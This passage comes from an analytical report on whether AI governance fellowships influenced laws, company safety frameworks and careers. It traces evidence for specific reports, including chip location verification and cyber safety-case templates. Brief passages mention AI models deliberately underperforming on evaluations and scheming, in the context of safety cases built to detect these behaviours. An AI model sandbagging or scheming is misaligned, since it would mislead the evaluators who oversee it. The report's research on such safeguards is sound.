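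Other groups were also advising NIST. GovAI alone sent it three responses to requests for information in 2024 and took part in the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. If NIST adopted a suggestion that both Covino and GovAI had made, readers couldn't tell from the revised text which of them it came from, or whether NIST's own staff had thought of it first.

Covino could also reach the Department of Homeland Security through his work as a contracted adviser at its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which IAPS says he planned to continue after the fellowship. If one of his ideas had reached the department's AI board, it could have come through that job rather than a fellowship report.

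When an American agency issues a binding rule, it has to respond to the significant comments it received, and it often explains in the final text which suggestions it accepted and why. If the Commerce Department finalizes its rule on cloud customers, researchers can look there for a response to Heim and Egan's comment. NIST has no such duty when it issues voluntary guidance, so a comment's influence is harder to trace. The influence of outside advisers on a bill is harder still to trace, because legislative staff can take a paragraph from anyone without recording the source.

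### International bodies

Claire Dennis spent her 2023 fellowship at ERA on what the United Nations could do about AI. She co-wrote *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* with people from the Simon Institute and the UN University, the UN's own research institution. The UN Secretary-General appointed an advisory body on AI that October, so people inside the UN were already looking for ideas.

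Her co-authors at the UN University could have brought the report to UN officials. They could also have raised the same ideas without her, which makes her own effect harder to isolate. If one of them said the report had mattered, that would be an author's opinion of their own work and wouldn't reach the third level.

According to ERA, Dennis describes the fellowship as a turning point in her career. ERA doesn't claim that the UN used her report, name a UN document that cites it, or quote a UN official. The report's title is also too general to help with the second level. The UN was already moving toward a role in AI governance, so a decision to take one wouldn't show that her report had influenced it. Showing that would require a particular proposal, such as an unusual design for a new body, and evidence that UN staff took it up after reading her report.

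ERA says that Dennis later "led the International Report on AI Safety" as a research scholar at GovAI. GovAI describes its own role as "offering support" to the report. She may have led GovAI's part of the work, which would make both descriptions fair, but ERA's sentence alone suggests a much larger role. Either way, the work was part of a later one-year post.

The influence of Sumaya Nur Adan's commentary on the international network of AI safety institutes is easier to test, because it made a specific proposal for three grades of membership. It also came out before the network's first meeting in November 2024. However, governments usually settle most of their agreements before delegates arrive at such a meeting, so a commentary published in the last few weeks is more likely to affect later meetings than that one.

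IAPS doesn't report a response from any of the governments involved. If the network did adopt the three grades, Adan could have influenced the decision in person as well as through the paper. IAPS's account, published a few months after the program, describes her as a senior adviser on AI risk at the British technology department, which also houses Britain's own institute.

Tereza Zoumpalova's consultation ahead of the AI summit in Paris doesn't fit the four levels well. IAPS's *Compute Policy* calls it the official consultation of experts and citizens, so the organizers had at least asked for the results. But if one of its recommendations appeared in a summit document, most of the credit would belong to whoever suggested it, though the organizers might never have heard it without a well-run consultation.

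### Reports by institute staff that people could mistake for fellows' work

Two well-known reports on AI regulation came from institutes that run fellowships, but summer fellows did not write them. Their authors had more time and better contacts than most fellows, yet the reports' influence is still hard to establish.

In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS researcher Asher Brass and IAPS consultant Onni Aarne propose a way to help stop people from smuggling advanced chips into China. A chip would exchange short messages with servers in known places. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the time a message takes sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. In their example, a message from a chip in Tokyo to a server in Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 kilometers of the server and makes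 a location in China implausible. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometers. That is too far to rule out China, so investigators would know to look more closely.

In May 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills that would require chip makers to add some form of location verification to chips before they are exported. The House version is the Chip Security Act. The IAPS report, published the year before, proposed the same general idea. That would be weak evidence at the second level, because Brass and Aarne's most distinctive suggestion is the particular method, and the bills leave the choice of method open.

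The sponsors gave other reasons for the bill. *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (Reuters, 2025) describes it as a response to reports, including some by Reuters, that controlled chips were still reaching China. Bill Huizenga, who introduced it in the House, spoke of stopping people from getting around export controls. His colleague Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said he knew the technical tools existed. Neither mentioned a think tank. The bill also came after the Trump administration decided to withdraw a broader rule on chip exports, which gave Congress more reason to act.

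Brass and Aarne's institute did become part of the debate over the bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate that companies could put location checks in place in as little as six months. It also cites an IAPS estimate that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Brass and Aarne had expected a few dozen servers and a total cost of under $1 million for several years. The journalist was evidently using different IAPS figures, so even this citation is more evidence of the institute's influence than of the original report's.

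Other groups also pushed for the bill. CAIS Action Fund, for example, published answers to objections that the checks would let the government spy on chip owners. Many of the people working on these questions also know one another. Brass and Aarne thank both Heim and Tim Fist, who led the paper on cloud providers, for their comments. An idea can reach Congress through any of several people who have read each other's drafts, and no one could identify that person from the text of a bill.

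During his IAPS fellowship in 2024, Tao Burga co-wrote a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on what security features built into chips could be worth to American chip companies. It is probably the primer on securing the chip supply chain that he, Fist and a third author published with the center that December, five months before the bill. Chip makers would have to carry out any location rule, so an argument that they could benefit from one might have made it easier for Congress to propose, but there is no public sign that it did. The sponsors' statements are about smuggling, and IAPS doesn't claim that Burga's paper influenced the bill.

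In the other report, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether EU rules on AI would spread to other countries. They thought this was likely for parts of the AI Act, because companies might find it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere than two versions, and foreign governments might copy the rules. They concluded that European officials should take special care over the details, since mistakes could spread too.

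Charlotte Siegmann was a "Predoc Fellow" at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute at the time, and Anderljung was GovAI's head of policy. Neither the report's title page nor its acknowledgements mention a summer fellowship, though Siegmann's title could easily lead someone to credit the report to one.

Their report seems like a good candidate for Weiss's second kind of use, because it gave officials a way to think about the stakes of the AI Act more than a clause to put in it. Other scholars have cited it for this, including in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article on the AI Act and global standards. But that article also says that European policymakers had already begun to describe their own policies in terms of the Brussels effect, citing a 2021 source that predates Siegmann and Anderljung's report by a year. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that the idea came from the legal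 scholar Anu Bradford. They applied it to AI in much more detail, and a claim of influence would need evidence that officials used some of that detail.

### How much the missing evidence means

Six of the twelve fellows in the 2024 IAPS cohort worked on something that a particular public body or meeting was deciding or could decide soon. This count includes the whole cohort to avoid relying on the most promising cases.

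| Fellow | Decision | Highest level with public evidence | Other possible explanations for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin Oueslati | EU code: assessing and reducing risks | First, through The Future Society | Other participants, a vice-chair from GovAI, his later job |
| Jonathan Schmidt | EU code: monitoring after release | None | The same |
| Christopher Covino | NIST guidance, Homeland Security board, Secure AI Act | None | Other groups' responses, his work at CISA |
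| Christian Chung | Security of AI that the US government buys | None | The White House budget office's own guidelines |
| Sumaya Nur Adan | Network of AI safety institutes | None from a government | Negotiations before the meeting, her advisory post |
| Tereza Zoumpalova | Paris summit | Doesn't apply | The people who answered the consultation |

Chung had worked for the US government as a foreign affairs analyst for more than a decade, so he may have known whom to send his work to. His framework built on guidelines that the White House budget office had already issued. If a later version of those guidelines resembled his framework, one would first have to check whether the similarities came from the earlier version.

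The other six fellows worked on broader questions or on tools for decisions that no one had yet scheduled. Ulysse Richard, for example, studied which confidence-building measures states might accept to make AI development more predictable. His work could matter to a negotiation years from now, but in 2024 there was no draft text to compare it with.

None of the six projects in the table reaches the second level. This is only weak evidence of failure, because most influence probably leaves no public trace. Suppose that when a fellow's work affects a decision, there is a 30% chance that public documents show it. If each project had a 10% chance of affecting a decision, the chance of finding no trace from any of them would be about 83%. If each had a 50% chance, it would still be about 38%. Finding no trace therefore favors the lower estimate over the higher one, but only by a factor of about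 two.

These numbers are invented, and the 30% matters most. That figure would be higher if programs followed up with officials, because programs would want to publicize a success. But IAPS published its account of the cohort before the EU had finished its code, so the account couldn't have reported a match with the final text.

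## Whether fellows' reports shaped AI companies' policies

An AI company can rewrite its safety framework without a vote or a public consultation. A fellow's report could therefore change a company's policy sooner than it could change a law, but outsiders are much less likely to find out. Four papers connected with GovAI seem like good candidates for having had such an effect, but only one of them clearly began in a fellowship, and the evidence that any of them reached a company is very weak.

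### How a report reaches a company

A report can shape a company's policy most directly when the company sends a draft of its safety framework to outside researchers and one of them suggests a change based on the report. In 2024, after a group of companies promised at the Seoul summit to write safety frameworks, GovAI gave feedback to "some of these companies".

Researchers can also brief company staff in person. That November, GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute held a conference on the Seoul commitments, with 51 papers and about 100 people from the companies, universities and civil society. In February 2025, GovAI held a closed reception in Paris on the role of outside organizations in safety frameworks. It took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets guests use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A company employee who picks up an idea at a meeting like that can't publicly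 credit the person it came from.

A third route is through a co-author who works at the company. Girish Sastry of OpenAI, for example, signed the response on computing power with two GovAI researchers. Such a co-author can take the paper's argument to colleagues but also bring the company's existing views into the paper.

Finally, the company may hire the fellow. GovAI says that former fellows have gone to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A former fellow who drafts a policy there has no reason to cite a report they wrote during the fellowship, even if much of the policy comes from it.

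The reports' influence on company policy is harder to observe than their influence on government policy. The Commerce Department published its proposed rule on cloud customers and invited comments, so anyone can compare the proposal with what came before it. A company usually publishes only the finished framework. It has no duty to release earlier drafts, list the people it consulted or explain why it rejected a suggestion, and its advisers may have agreed to keep their advice confidential. In system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests, companies mostly explain what they did rather than where they got the idea.

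The text of a framework may also differ from what the company does. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that even a company's board and many of its employees may not know whether it is following its own framework. A fellow could change a sentence in a framework without changing the company's practices, or a safety team could adopt a fellow's method without ever mentioning it in public.

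### A fellowship paper on assessing risk

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, is the paper that most clearly came out of a fellowship. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that does as well as people on a wide variety of mental tasks. According to a footnote in the paper, Koessler worked on the project during GovAI's 2023 winter fellowship.

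They reviewed methods that finance, aviation, nuclear power and biology laboratories use to assess risk, and picked ten that AI companies could use for catastrophic risks. Three of these they recommended strongly:

- a taxonomy, which sorts risks into categories so that people are less likely to overlook one
- the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining experts' forecasts
- a risk matrix, which plots how likely each risk is against how bad it would be

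The other seven include bow tie analysis and cross-impact analysis. A bow tie analysis is a diagram that shows the causes of an accident on one side, its consequences on the other, and the measures meant to stop each. In a cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how much one event would change the likelihood of another.

Companies could start using most of the methods in Koessler and Schuett's paper immediately, which makes the paper useful but its influence very hard to trace. Koessler and Schuett say the methods will be obvious to risk managers in other industries, and they assume that AI companies already use some of them. They took their starting list from an international standard that any company can buy. If a 2026 framework contains a risk matrix, the staff who wrote it could have got the idea from the standard, a consultant or a previous job at a bank.

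The paper's more general advice is no easier to trace. Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks before training a model and again before releasing it. They cite a survey of 51 experts, some of them from the AI companies, in which 94% already agreed that companies should assess risks before training and 98% that they should do so before release. A company could therefore have adopted both practices without being influenced by the paper.

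A company's use of cross-impact analysis would be better evidence of the paper's influence, because the method is less common and AI companies have no obvious reason to choose it. It would still be modest evidence unless the company also cited the paper.

The paper may have had more effect inside GovAI. Koessler later co-wrote a GovAI paper on safety cases with Schuett and three others, so the fellowship probably helped prepare her for later work on what companies should do. This kind of influence, through a person's career, doesn't require a company to have read the 2023 paper.

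### The safety-case template

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators and railways already write them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how an AI company could write one about the risk of cyberattacks. It uses what they call an inability argument, which is that the model isn't capable enough to add much risk, even with no safeguards.

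The template starts from the claim that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test:

1. The company separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones that nobody has seen before.
2. For familiar attacks, it picks the easiest ways the model could help someone do harm. One example is a person with no technical training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a country's infrastructure.
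3. It chooses test tasks that stand in for that attack, such as exercises in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
4. It measures whether the model could raise the untrained person's performance to that of an apprentice in cybersecurity. If the model can't manage this in the easiest cases, harder ones are less of a concern.
5. It shows that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and that the model wasn't deliberately doing badly.

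A company can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of. For those, Goemans and colleagues want evidence that the company will watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case when it finds one, and have an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They also list ways the whole argument could fail, such as testers under commercial pressure choosing tasks they know the model is bad at.

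It isn't clear that the paper was a fellow's project. The Bennett School of Public Policy's profile of the lead author, *Arthur Goemans*, says he was once a GovAI summer fellow and has worked on methods for safety cases, but doesn't connect the two. The paper gives GovAI as his affiliation without mentioning a fellowship. Four of the seven authors worked at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), so even if he began the paper as a fellow, much of the credit would belong to a government body.

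The paper reached people at AI companies. Goemans and colleagues thank Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Anne le Roux, a former GovAI manager who had left for Anthropic in early 2023, for feedback or input. This is about the strongest first-level evidence possible without a citation, because someone in a position to use the ideas responded to them, but it doesn't show that either company did anything differently.

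Google DeepMind has since published its own safety case, arguing that a model is not capable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and raised new concerns that affect the scope DeepMind can claim for it. Because a DeepMind employee had commented on the template, the company's later publication of an inability argument at first looks like evidence at the second level.

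The resemblance has better explanations, and Google DeepMind could have arrived at a safety case about scheming without a template about cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues took the idea of an inability argument from an earlier paper by Clymer and others, and they say that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already expressed interest in safety cases. GovAI's companion paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), sketches the same kind of argument. Shah co-wrote a 2024 paper specifically about safety cases for scheming.

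A published cyber safety case would be a much better test. If it treated new kinds of attack separately and addressed them with monitoring, a revision procedure and an emergency shutdown, its match with the template would be hard to attribute to chance. But a company may never publish a case in this form, because the template works only for models that are bad at hacking. By April 2026, OpenAI was deciding which defenders should get access to its models' advanced cyber capabilities. For models that capable, a company would have to argue instead that its safeguards work.

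### Compliance reviews and coordinated pausing

Homewood and colleagues, in their paper on compliance reviews, examine how an outside organization could check whether a company is following its own framework. They don't assess whether the framework itself is good. They discuss who would do the review, what the reviewers would see, how they would judge compliance, what they would publish, what would happen if the company failed, and how often to repeat the review.

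For each question, they offer a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer. In the minimal version, one of the four big accounting firms reads documents about how the company is organized, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the middle version, an accounting firm conducts a review every 12 months, interviewing staff and working with a specialist in testing AI models. The company delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. The comprehensive version adds technical evidence and a public summary.

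They also take the risks of review seriously, since reviewers see secrets that an attacker would want. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a security mistake during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

Homewood and colleagues say that Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42 had already committed to such reviews when the paper came out in May 2025, so it can't have caused those commitments. It could have affected how the companies carried them out, or persuaded others to make the same promise. A later framework that paired an accounting firm with a specialist in AI testing would be better evidence of the paper's influence than one that required annual reviews, because auditors everywhere work to that schedule.

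The paper is also a doubtful example of a fellow's work. GovAI lists Aidan Homewood among the Research Scholars who joined in 2025, which is a one-year post, and credits the paper to its researchers. The paper has 14 authors from at least seven organizations, so even if a company did adopt part of it, it would be nearly impossible to tell what one junior author contributed.

*Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023, proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause some of its work and tell other developers, who would pause similar work until it was safe to continue. It is unclear whether the paper began as a fellowship project. The proposal would be easy to recognize in a company's policy, because few companies would promise to stop their own research over a competitor's test results unless somebody had suggested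 it.

Some companies' policies have gone in nearly the opposite direction. Homewood and colleagues say that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. Such a policy can let a company relax its protections when a competitor releases a dangerous model, which under coordinated pausing would be a reason to stop. GovAI's researchers have published concerns about companies lowering their protections in this way, which suggests that the companies had not taken the institute's advice on this point.

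| Paper | Began in a fellowship? | Element worth looking for | Known connection to a company's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (2023) | Yes, GovAI winter 2023 | Cross-impact analysis | None reported |
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | Not established | A pause because of a competitor's test results | None reported; some policies point the other way |
| Cyber safety case (2024) | Possibly; the lead author was once a summer fellow | Monitoring and emergency shutdown for new kinds of attack | Feedback from people at AI companies |
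| Compliance reviews (2025) | Probably not | An accounting firm paired with an AI testing firm | Two companies had made the commitment earlier |

The last column is based on what GovAI and the papers' authors report, not on a search of the companies' frameworks and system cards from 2025 and 2026. Those documents could cite any of the four papers in ways the column misses.

### Early access for cyber defenders

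Of the fellows' ideas, the one in Jamie Bernardi's 2024 project at IAPS most resembles something AI companies later did. IAPS says he worked on agreements under which AI developers would give defense agencies early access to their models, and proposed "practical frameworks for implementation". The argument for early access is that a model that can find software flaws helps whoever gets it first, so the people who repair those flaws should have a head start.

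In 2026 companies began to do something similar. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first organizations in its Trusted Access for Cyber program, including open-source security teams, vulnerability researchers and large companies. OpenAI wants to give defenders wide access to advanced cyber capabilities, with more access for those it has more reason to trust. Anthropic has a restricted program called Glasswing.

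The closest match to Bernardi's subject is in Australia, where, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, OpenAI has set up a Trusted Access partnership that gives verified defenders advanced AI tools. Like Bernardi's agreements, it is between a developer and a government. OpenAI's wider program is less similar to his project, since most of the participants OpenAI describes are not government agencies.

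It is unclear whether anything besides resemblance connects the two. IAPS doesn't name a company that read Bernardi's proposals or say that he sent them to one. His plans also seem to have changed during the fellowship, and companies may not have been his main audience. IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi*, a profile from around the start of the fellowship, says he would look for proposals that governments could act on to help society adapt to advanced AI. That plan followed from a paper he had co-written as a GovAI winter fellow earlier the same year.

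His host institute, IAPS, continued to work on the subject. Its *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches to what it calls differential access: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default while still favoring defenders. IAPS has also set out steps by which developers would assess what a model can do, set goals, and choose defenders partly by how securely they can use it. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, also from IAPS, describes companies' current programs as examples of differential access. The programs fit the institute's term, but that doesn't show that the companies got the idea from IAPS. If they did, these later publications are a more likely source than a fellow's 2024 project.

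The companies also had good reasons to come up with the idea on their own. According to an article in Lawfare, models seem much better at finding flaws than at producing safe repairs, which programmers have to test so that they don't break other software. Restricting access gives defenders time to catch up before attackers have the same tools. Similarly, security researchers have long told software makers about flaws privately before publishing them. A company whose model is good at hacking has few alternatives besides releasing it to everyone or to no one.

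The resemblance adds little evidence of influence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thought in 2024 that there was a 2% chance of Bernardi's project leading a company to create such a program, and an 80% chance that the company would create one anyway if it didn't. Learning in 2026 that the program exists should raise the 2% to only about 2.5%. If the program also had an unusual feature from his proposal, one that would appear in half of the programs he had influenced and in one in twenty of the others, the figure would rise to about 20%, and coincidence would still be more likely.

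Bernardi's case therefore doesn't reach even the first level. A dated email to a company, or a company employee who remembered talking with him, would be enough to put it there.

### GovAI's advice and the fellows' work

GovAI says advising AI companies on their frameworks was one of its main activities in 2025, and its director reports a growing number of requests for this advice. This is reasonable evidence that companies consult the institute, but it comes from GovAI itself, which doesn't name any of the companies or any change that followed.

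GovAI credits the advice to its "researchers", who are mostly permanent staff and Research Scholars, so the advice is not evidence about the fellows. A fellow's finding could still get into it, because a company may ask the fellow's supervisor for comments. The fellowship would then have had an effect, but possibly only the supervisor would know.

GovAI has close personal ties to Google DeepMind. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, is now the company's director of frontier safety and governance, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. He sat on GovAI's board until 2024. He is therefore an obvious reader for a GovAI paper on safety frameworks. But if the company's policy resembles GovAI's work, that could be because Dafoe already held similar views before most of the fellows arrived.

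The technical project *Deep Ignorance* has the same gap in its evidence, since there is no sign that it led to Anthropic's similar findings.

Getting past the first level would require records that are mostly not public. Programs could keep dated copies of whatever fellows and their supervisors send to companies. Someone could then compare each suggestion with the versions of the framework before and after it. A company could help a great deal by publishing a list of the outside comments it accepted, as American agencies often do with binding rules. Former employees who worked on a framework could say which papers the team discussed, and they would have less reason than GovAI to overstate the papers' influence.

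A researcher could compare companies to find out whether one would have done the same thing anyway. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 with published frameworks in May 2025, and GovAI had advised only some of the companies that promised to write one. If a fellow's unusual suggestion appeared soon afterwards in the frameworks of the companies that had received it and in no others, that would be a reason to think the suggestion mattered. However, companies that ask for advice may already be more careful, and 12 is a very small number to compare. GovAI would also first have to say which companies it advised.

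## Influence through the jobs fellows take afterwards

A former fellow who joins a regulator can use what they learned for years, even if nobody there reads their report. Many programs regard this as their main contribution. They can show where some of their alumni work, but they have much less evidence that the fellowship led to those jobs.

### Dafoe's two models

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, contrasts two ways of valuing research. On the "product model", research funding buys written answers to specific questions. This suits vaccine research, where everyone knows in advance what the finished product is for. On the "field building model", most of the value comes from helping researchers become more competent, meet each other and gain the authority to be heard, and from helping the field get better at training junior people and finding them jobs. Dafoe, who was running GovAI at the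 time, estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from these benefits rather than the written product.

Dafoe's main reason is that nobody can write the right plan many years early. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee some of the dangers. But when governments discussed international control of nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on things Wells couldn't have known, such as espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the negotiators' personalities. Dafoe thinks the most useful people at such a moment are experts who can adapt what they know and whom the decision-makers already trust. He expects almost any early plan for international control of AI to fail, but thinks people learn a lot by trying to write one.

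Dafoe adds that aiming to produce good research may still be the best way to build the field. Governments award science grants on the merits of the research, even when they fund science partly so that the country has trained people.

Programs also have practical reasons to judge their success by fellows' later careers. They can look up a former fellow's job within a year, while a report's effect on a regulation may never become public. Their largest funder often gives money specifically to bring people into the field. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls research contributions "not the main goal" of its fellowship.

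Judged by the jobs fellows take afterwards, a summer can be successful even if the fellow writes a weak report. They might learn a law well enough to advise on it later, or discover that research doesn't suit them before spending four years on a PhD. Catherine Brewer's 2022 project at Cambridge, on AI and state surveillance, led to a recorded talk, but the university's researchers mentioned no paper. Brewer then did a summer fellowship at GovAI, and ERA now lists her at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Counting only papers would miss her move to a funder, which is the most important thing that followed because a grantmaker can affect far more research than one fellow could write.

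However, a weak report can also make the fellowship less useful to other people. One benefit on Dafoe's list is giving authority to people with thoughtful views. If a program gives every fellow the same title, it also lends authority to those who did poor work, and employers can't tell them from those who did good work.

### The career figures

GovAI says in its annual report for 2025 that about 60% of former fellows hold a lasting job in AI governance a year after the program. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields. Those fields include AI safety work outside governance, so the share working on AI risk of any kind is probably higher.

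GovAI doesn't say how many alumni it traced or what counts as a longer-term role. If it found only half of them, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The figure must also describe earlier and smaller cohorts, because GovAI wrote the report at the start of 2026, when none of the 2025 fellows had been gone for a year. GovAI says in the same report that it has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, so it should be able to publish a better-documented figure.

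The Center on Long-Term Risk says on its fellowship page, updated in 2026, that most of the researchers it hired over the last four years were former fellows. This shows that the fellowship is its main way of recruiting, but not how likely a fellow is to get a job there. If the center had hired five researchers, four of them former fellows, "most" would be accurate, but those four would be only 17% of the 23 people it offered fellowships in 2023 and 2024 alone.

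The page also describes what seven past fellows did next. Three joined the center's staff, two received grants from its fund and two continued their doctorates. The center was therefore still funding five of the seven, so their careers are little evidence of whether other employers valued the fellowship.

ERA gives no placement rate. Of the 27 alumni it chose to name on its website, three are at the UK AI Security Institute and one is at its American counterpart. Seven are at GovAI, IAPS or LawAI, which run fellowships themselves, and others work at companies and think tanks. The page is partly out of date, since it lists Claire Dennis at GovAI in one place and says in another that she now works at Microsoft.

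After its 2023 program, ERA published profiles of six alumni but cautioned that they were neither a representative sample nor proof of its impact. It said it might publish a separate evaluation.

*Where do AI safety fellows go*, by Christopher Clay, gives the broadest figure, and it comes from outside the programs. Clay looked up more than 600 current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and IAPS, and reports that 80% of alumni now work in AI safety. He calls the result preliminary because he used AI tools to extract the data and had no formal definition of AI safety work. The 80% isn't comparable with GovAI's 60% because Clay included technical fellowships and counted a wider range of jobs.

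Clay also found that 21.5% of the people in his dataset had done at least one other fellowship. Among ERA's alumni, 20.2% later did another. More than one program can therefore take credit for the same career. Calvin Duff, for example, spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, then did a winter fellowship at GovAI, and became a senior fellow at IAPS in 2026, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. If he takes a government job on AI next, both programs could fairly list him, but his Foreign Office experience may explain the job better than either fellowship.

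### Selection

GovAI received about 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before. With 81 fellows, it accepted roughly one application in 220, or one in 240 if the director's figure of 74 fellows is correct. In 2019 it accepted about one in 50. Some people may have applied to more than one of the three rounds in 2025, so an individual's chances were probably a little better.

The number of serious applicants may be much smaller. MATS, a large fellowship that mainly covers technical AI safety, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among people who completed every stage of the application, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. GovAI doesn't give an equivalent figure. A rejected applicant to ERA's winter 2026 round wrote under the program's announcement that there had apparently been over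 3,000 applications for 30 places, but ERA doesn't confirm this there.

A program this selective could have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. Iyngkarran Kumar had spent most of two years of his degree studying existential risk from AI before he came to Cambridge. He had taken a course on the subject, organized a reading group and written his dissertation on how neural networks work internally. After the fellowship he became a research assistant forecasting the effects of AI, and he told ERA it was "highly likely" that he wouldn't have had that job without the fellowship. He may be right about that job, since he credits the people he met, but someone with his record would probably have looked for another way into the field.

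The 2022 joint survey of the Stanford, Swiss and Cambridge programs supports this. Fellows estimated how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. Their average estimate was already about 0.8 at the start, and it didn't measurably rise over the summer.

Fellows' commitment had little room to rise, and the analyst could follow only 25 fellows from start to end. The question was also about intentions. A fellow can be just as determined in September as in June and still have a much better chance of getting a job, thanks to a reference and a few introductions. So the survey is evidence that the programs didn't make fellows more committed, but it provides little evidence about whether they helped committed people succeed.

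The Swiss fellows were the exception. They started out less committed, and their answers changed more, with one large rise and four large drops. The Swiss program had about 80 applicants for 21 places, while Cambridge had about 650 for 24. The Swiss program also chose some people who knew little about existential risk, because its organizers thought a fellowship could make more difference to them. An organizer of that summer's Chicago program, which wasn't part of the survey, said that about two-thirds of its fellows were new to the subject or to effective altruism, and that newcomers came to see the work as far more important.

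A program that accepts people already committed to AI governance will report a high placement rate but may change few careers. If it accepts newcomers instead, more fellows will leave the field, but those who stay are more likely to be there because of the program. A funder that compares programs only by placement rates will favor those that accept committed applicants.

### Measuring the difference a fellowship makes

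The obvious way to measure a fellowship's effect on careers is to compare fellows with applicants who nearly got in. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, looked for such comparisons from 17 programs, including ERA and MATS but not GovAI, IAPS or the Center on Long-Term Risk. None had published any comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

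Thomas-Walters, a specialist in evaluation who is new to AI safety, proposes using regression discontinuity. A program uses its old application scores to identify everyone near the cutoff, then looks up what they were doing 18 months later. If people just above the cutoff are much more likely to work in the field than people just below it, the fellowship probably made the difference, because the two groups were almost equally promising when they applied. Most of the information is public, so the program needn't survey anyone, but it would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data this way.

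This works best when small differences in score are mostly noise, and Thomas-Walters gives some evidence that they are. A senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers when he first knew them and again later. The changes in his ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and he had initially rated one of the two strongest people below average.

Small cohorts make the effect hard to detect. The table below uses GovAI's 60% and invented figures for the near-miss applicants. The last column gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

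| Near-miss applicants in the field a year later | Difference | Extra people in the field per 81 fellows | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 points | 32 | About 20 |
| 40% | 20 points | 16 | About 95 |
| 50% | 10 points | 8 | About 385 |
| 55% | 5 points | 4 | About 1,530 |

GovAI expected to host around 100 fellows in 2026. A simple comparison of one year's fellows with an equal number of applicants who narrowly missed selection could therefore detect a difference of 20 percentage points, while detecting a 10-point difference would take about four years of data. A regression discontinuity would take longer still because it uses only people close to the cutoff. Thomas-Walters suggests that programs pool their data, which would give an answer sooner but would hide differences between programs.

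Even a clear difference wouldn't show how much the field had gained because, as Thomas-Walters points out, a fellow's employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. If that were true of half the jobs in the table's second row, the 16 extra people would be a gain of only eight. To find out, someone would have to ask employers who else was on the shortlist.

In the discussion of her post, a staff member at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said it runs each program mostly for its three best participants, and a comparison around the cutoff would leave them out. Thomas-Walters replied to another commenter's similar point that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points may be true, in which case the method would measure the benefit of adding places better than the benefit of having the program at all.

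A lottery among applicants of similar quality would provide stronger evidence. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that accepting slightly weaker people could have serious consequences if very advanced AI is only a few years away. That is a serious argument against a lottery, but not against looking up applicants a program has already rejected.

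A few organizations outside AI governance have tried such methods:

- Future Academy, a careers program, surveyed the 30 best applicants it had rejected. Fourteen replied, and ten of them had done nothing similar instead. This suggests that many of the rejected applicants had no close substitute, but more than half of the group didn't answer.
- Leaf, which runs programs for talented teenagers, did a follow-up study of a 2023 fellowship and found disappointing results. It then gave residential programs a lower priority, according to *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*.
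- Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes randomized trials of one-hour advice calls and a nine-week online course. The organization registered both trials in advance but warns of some problems with the methods.

None of these tested an AI governance fellowship, but they show that organizations can do this kind of follow-up and change their plans because of it. ML4Good says it will try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

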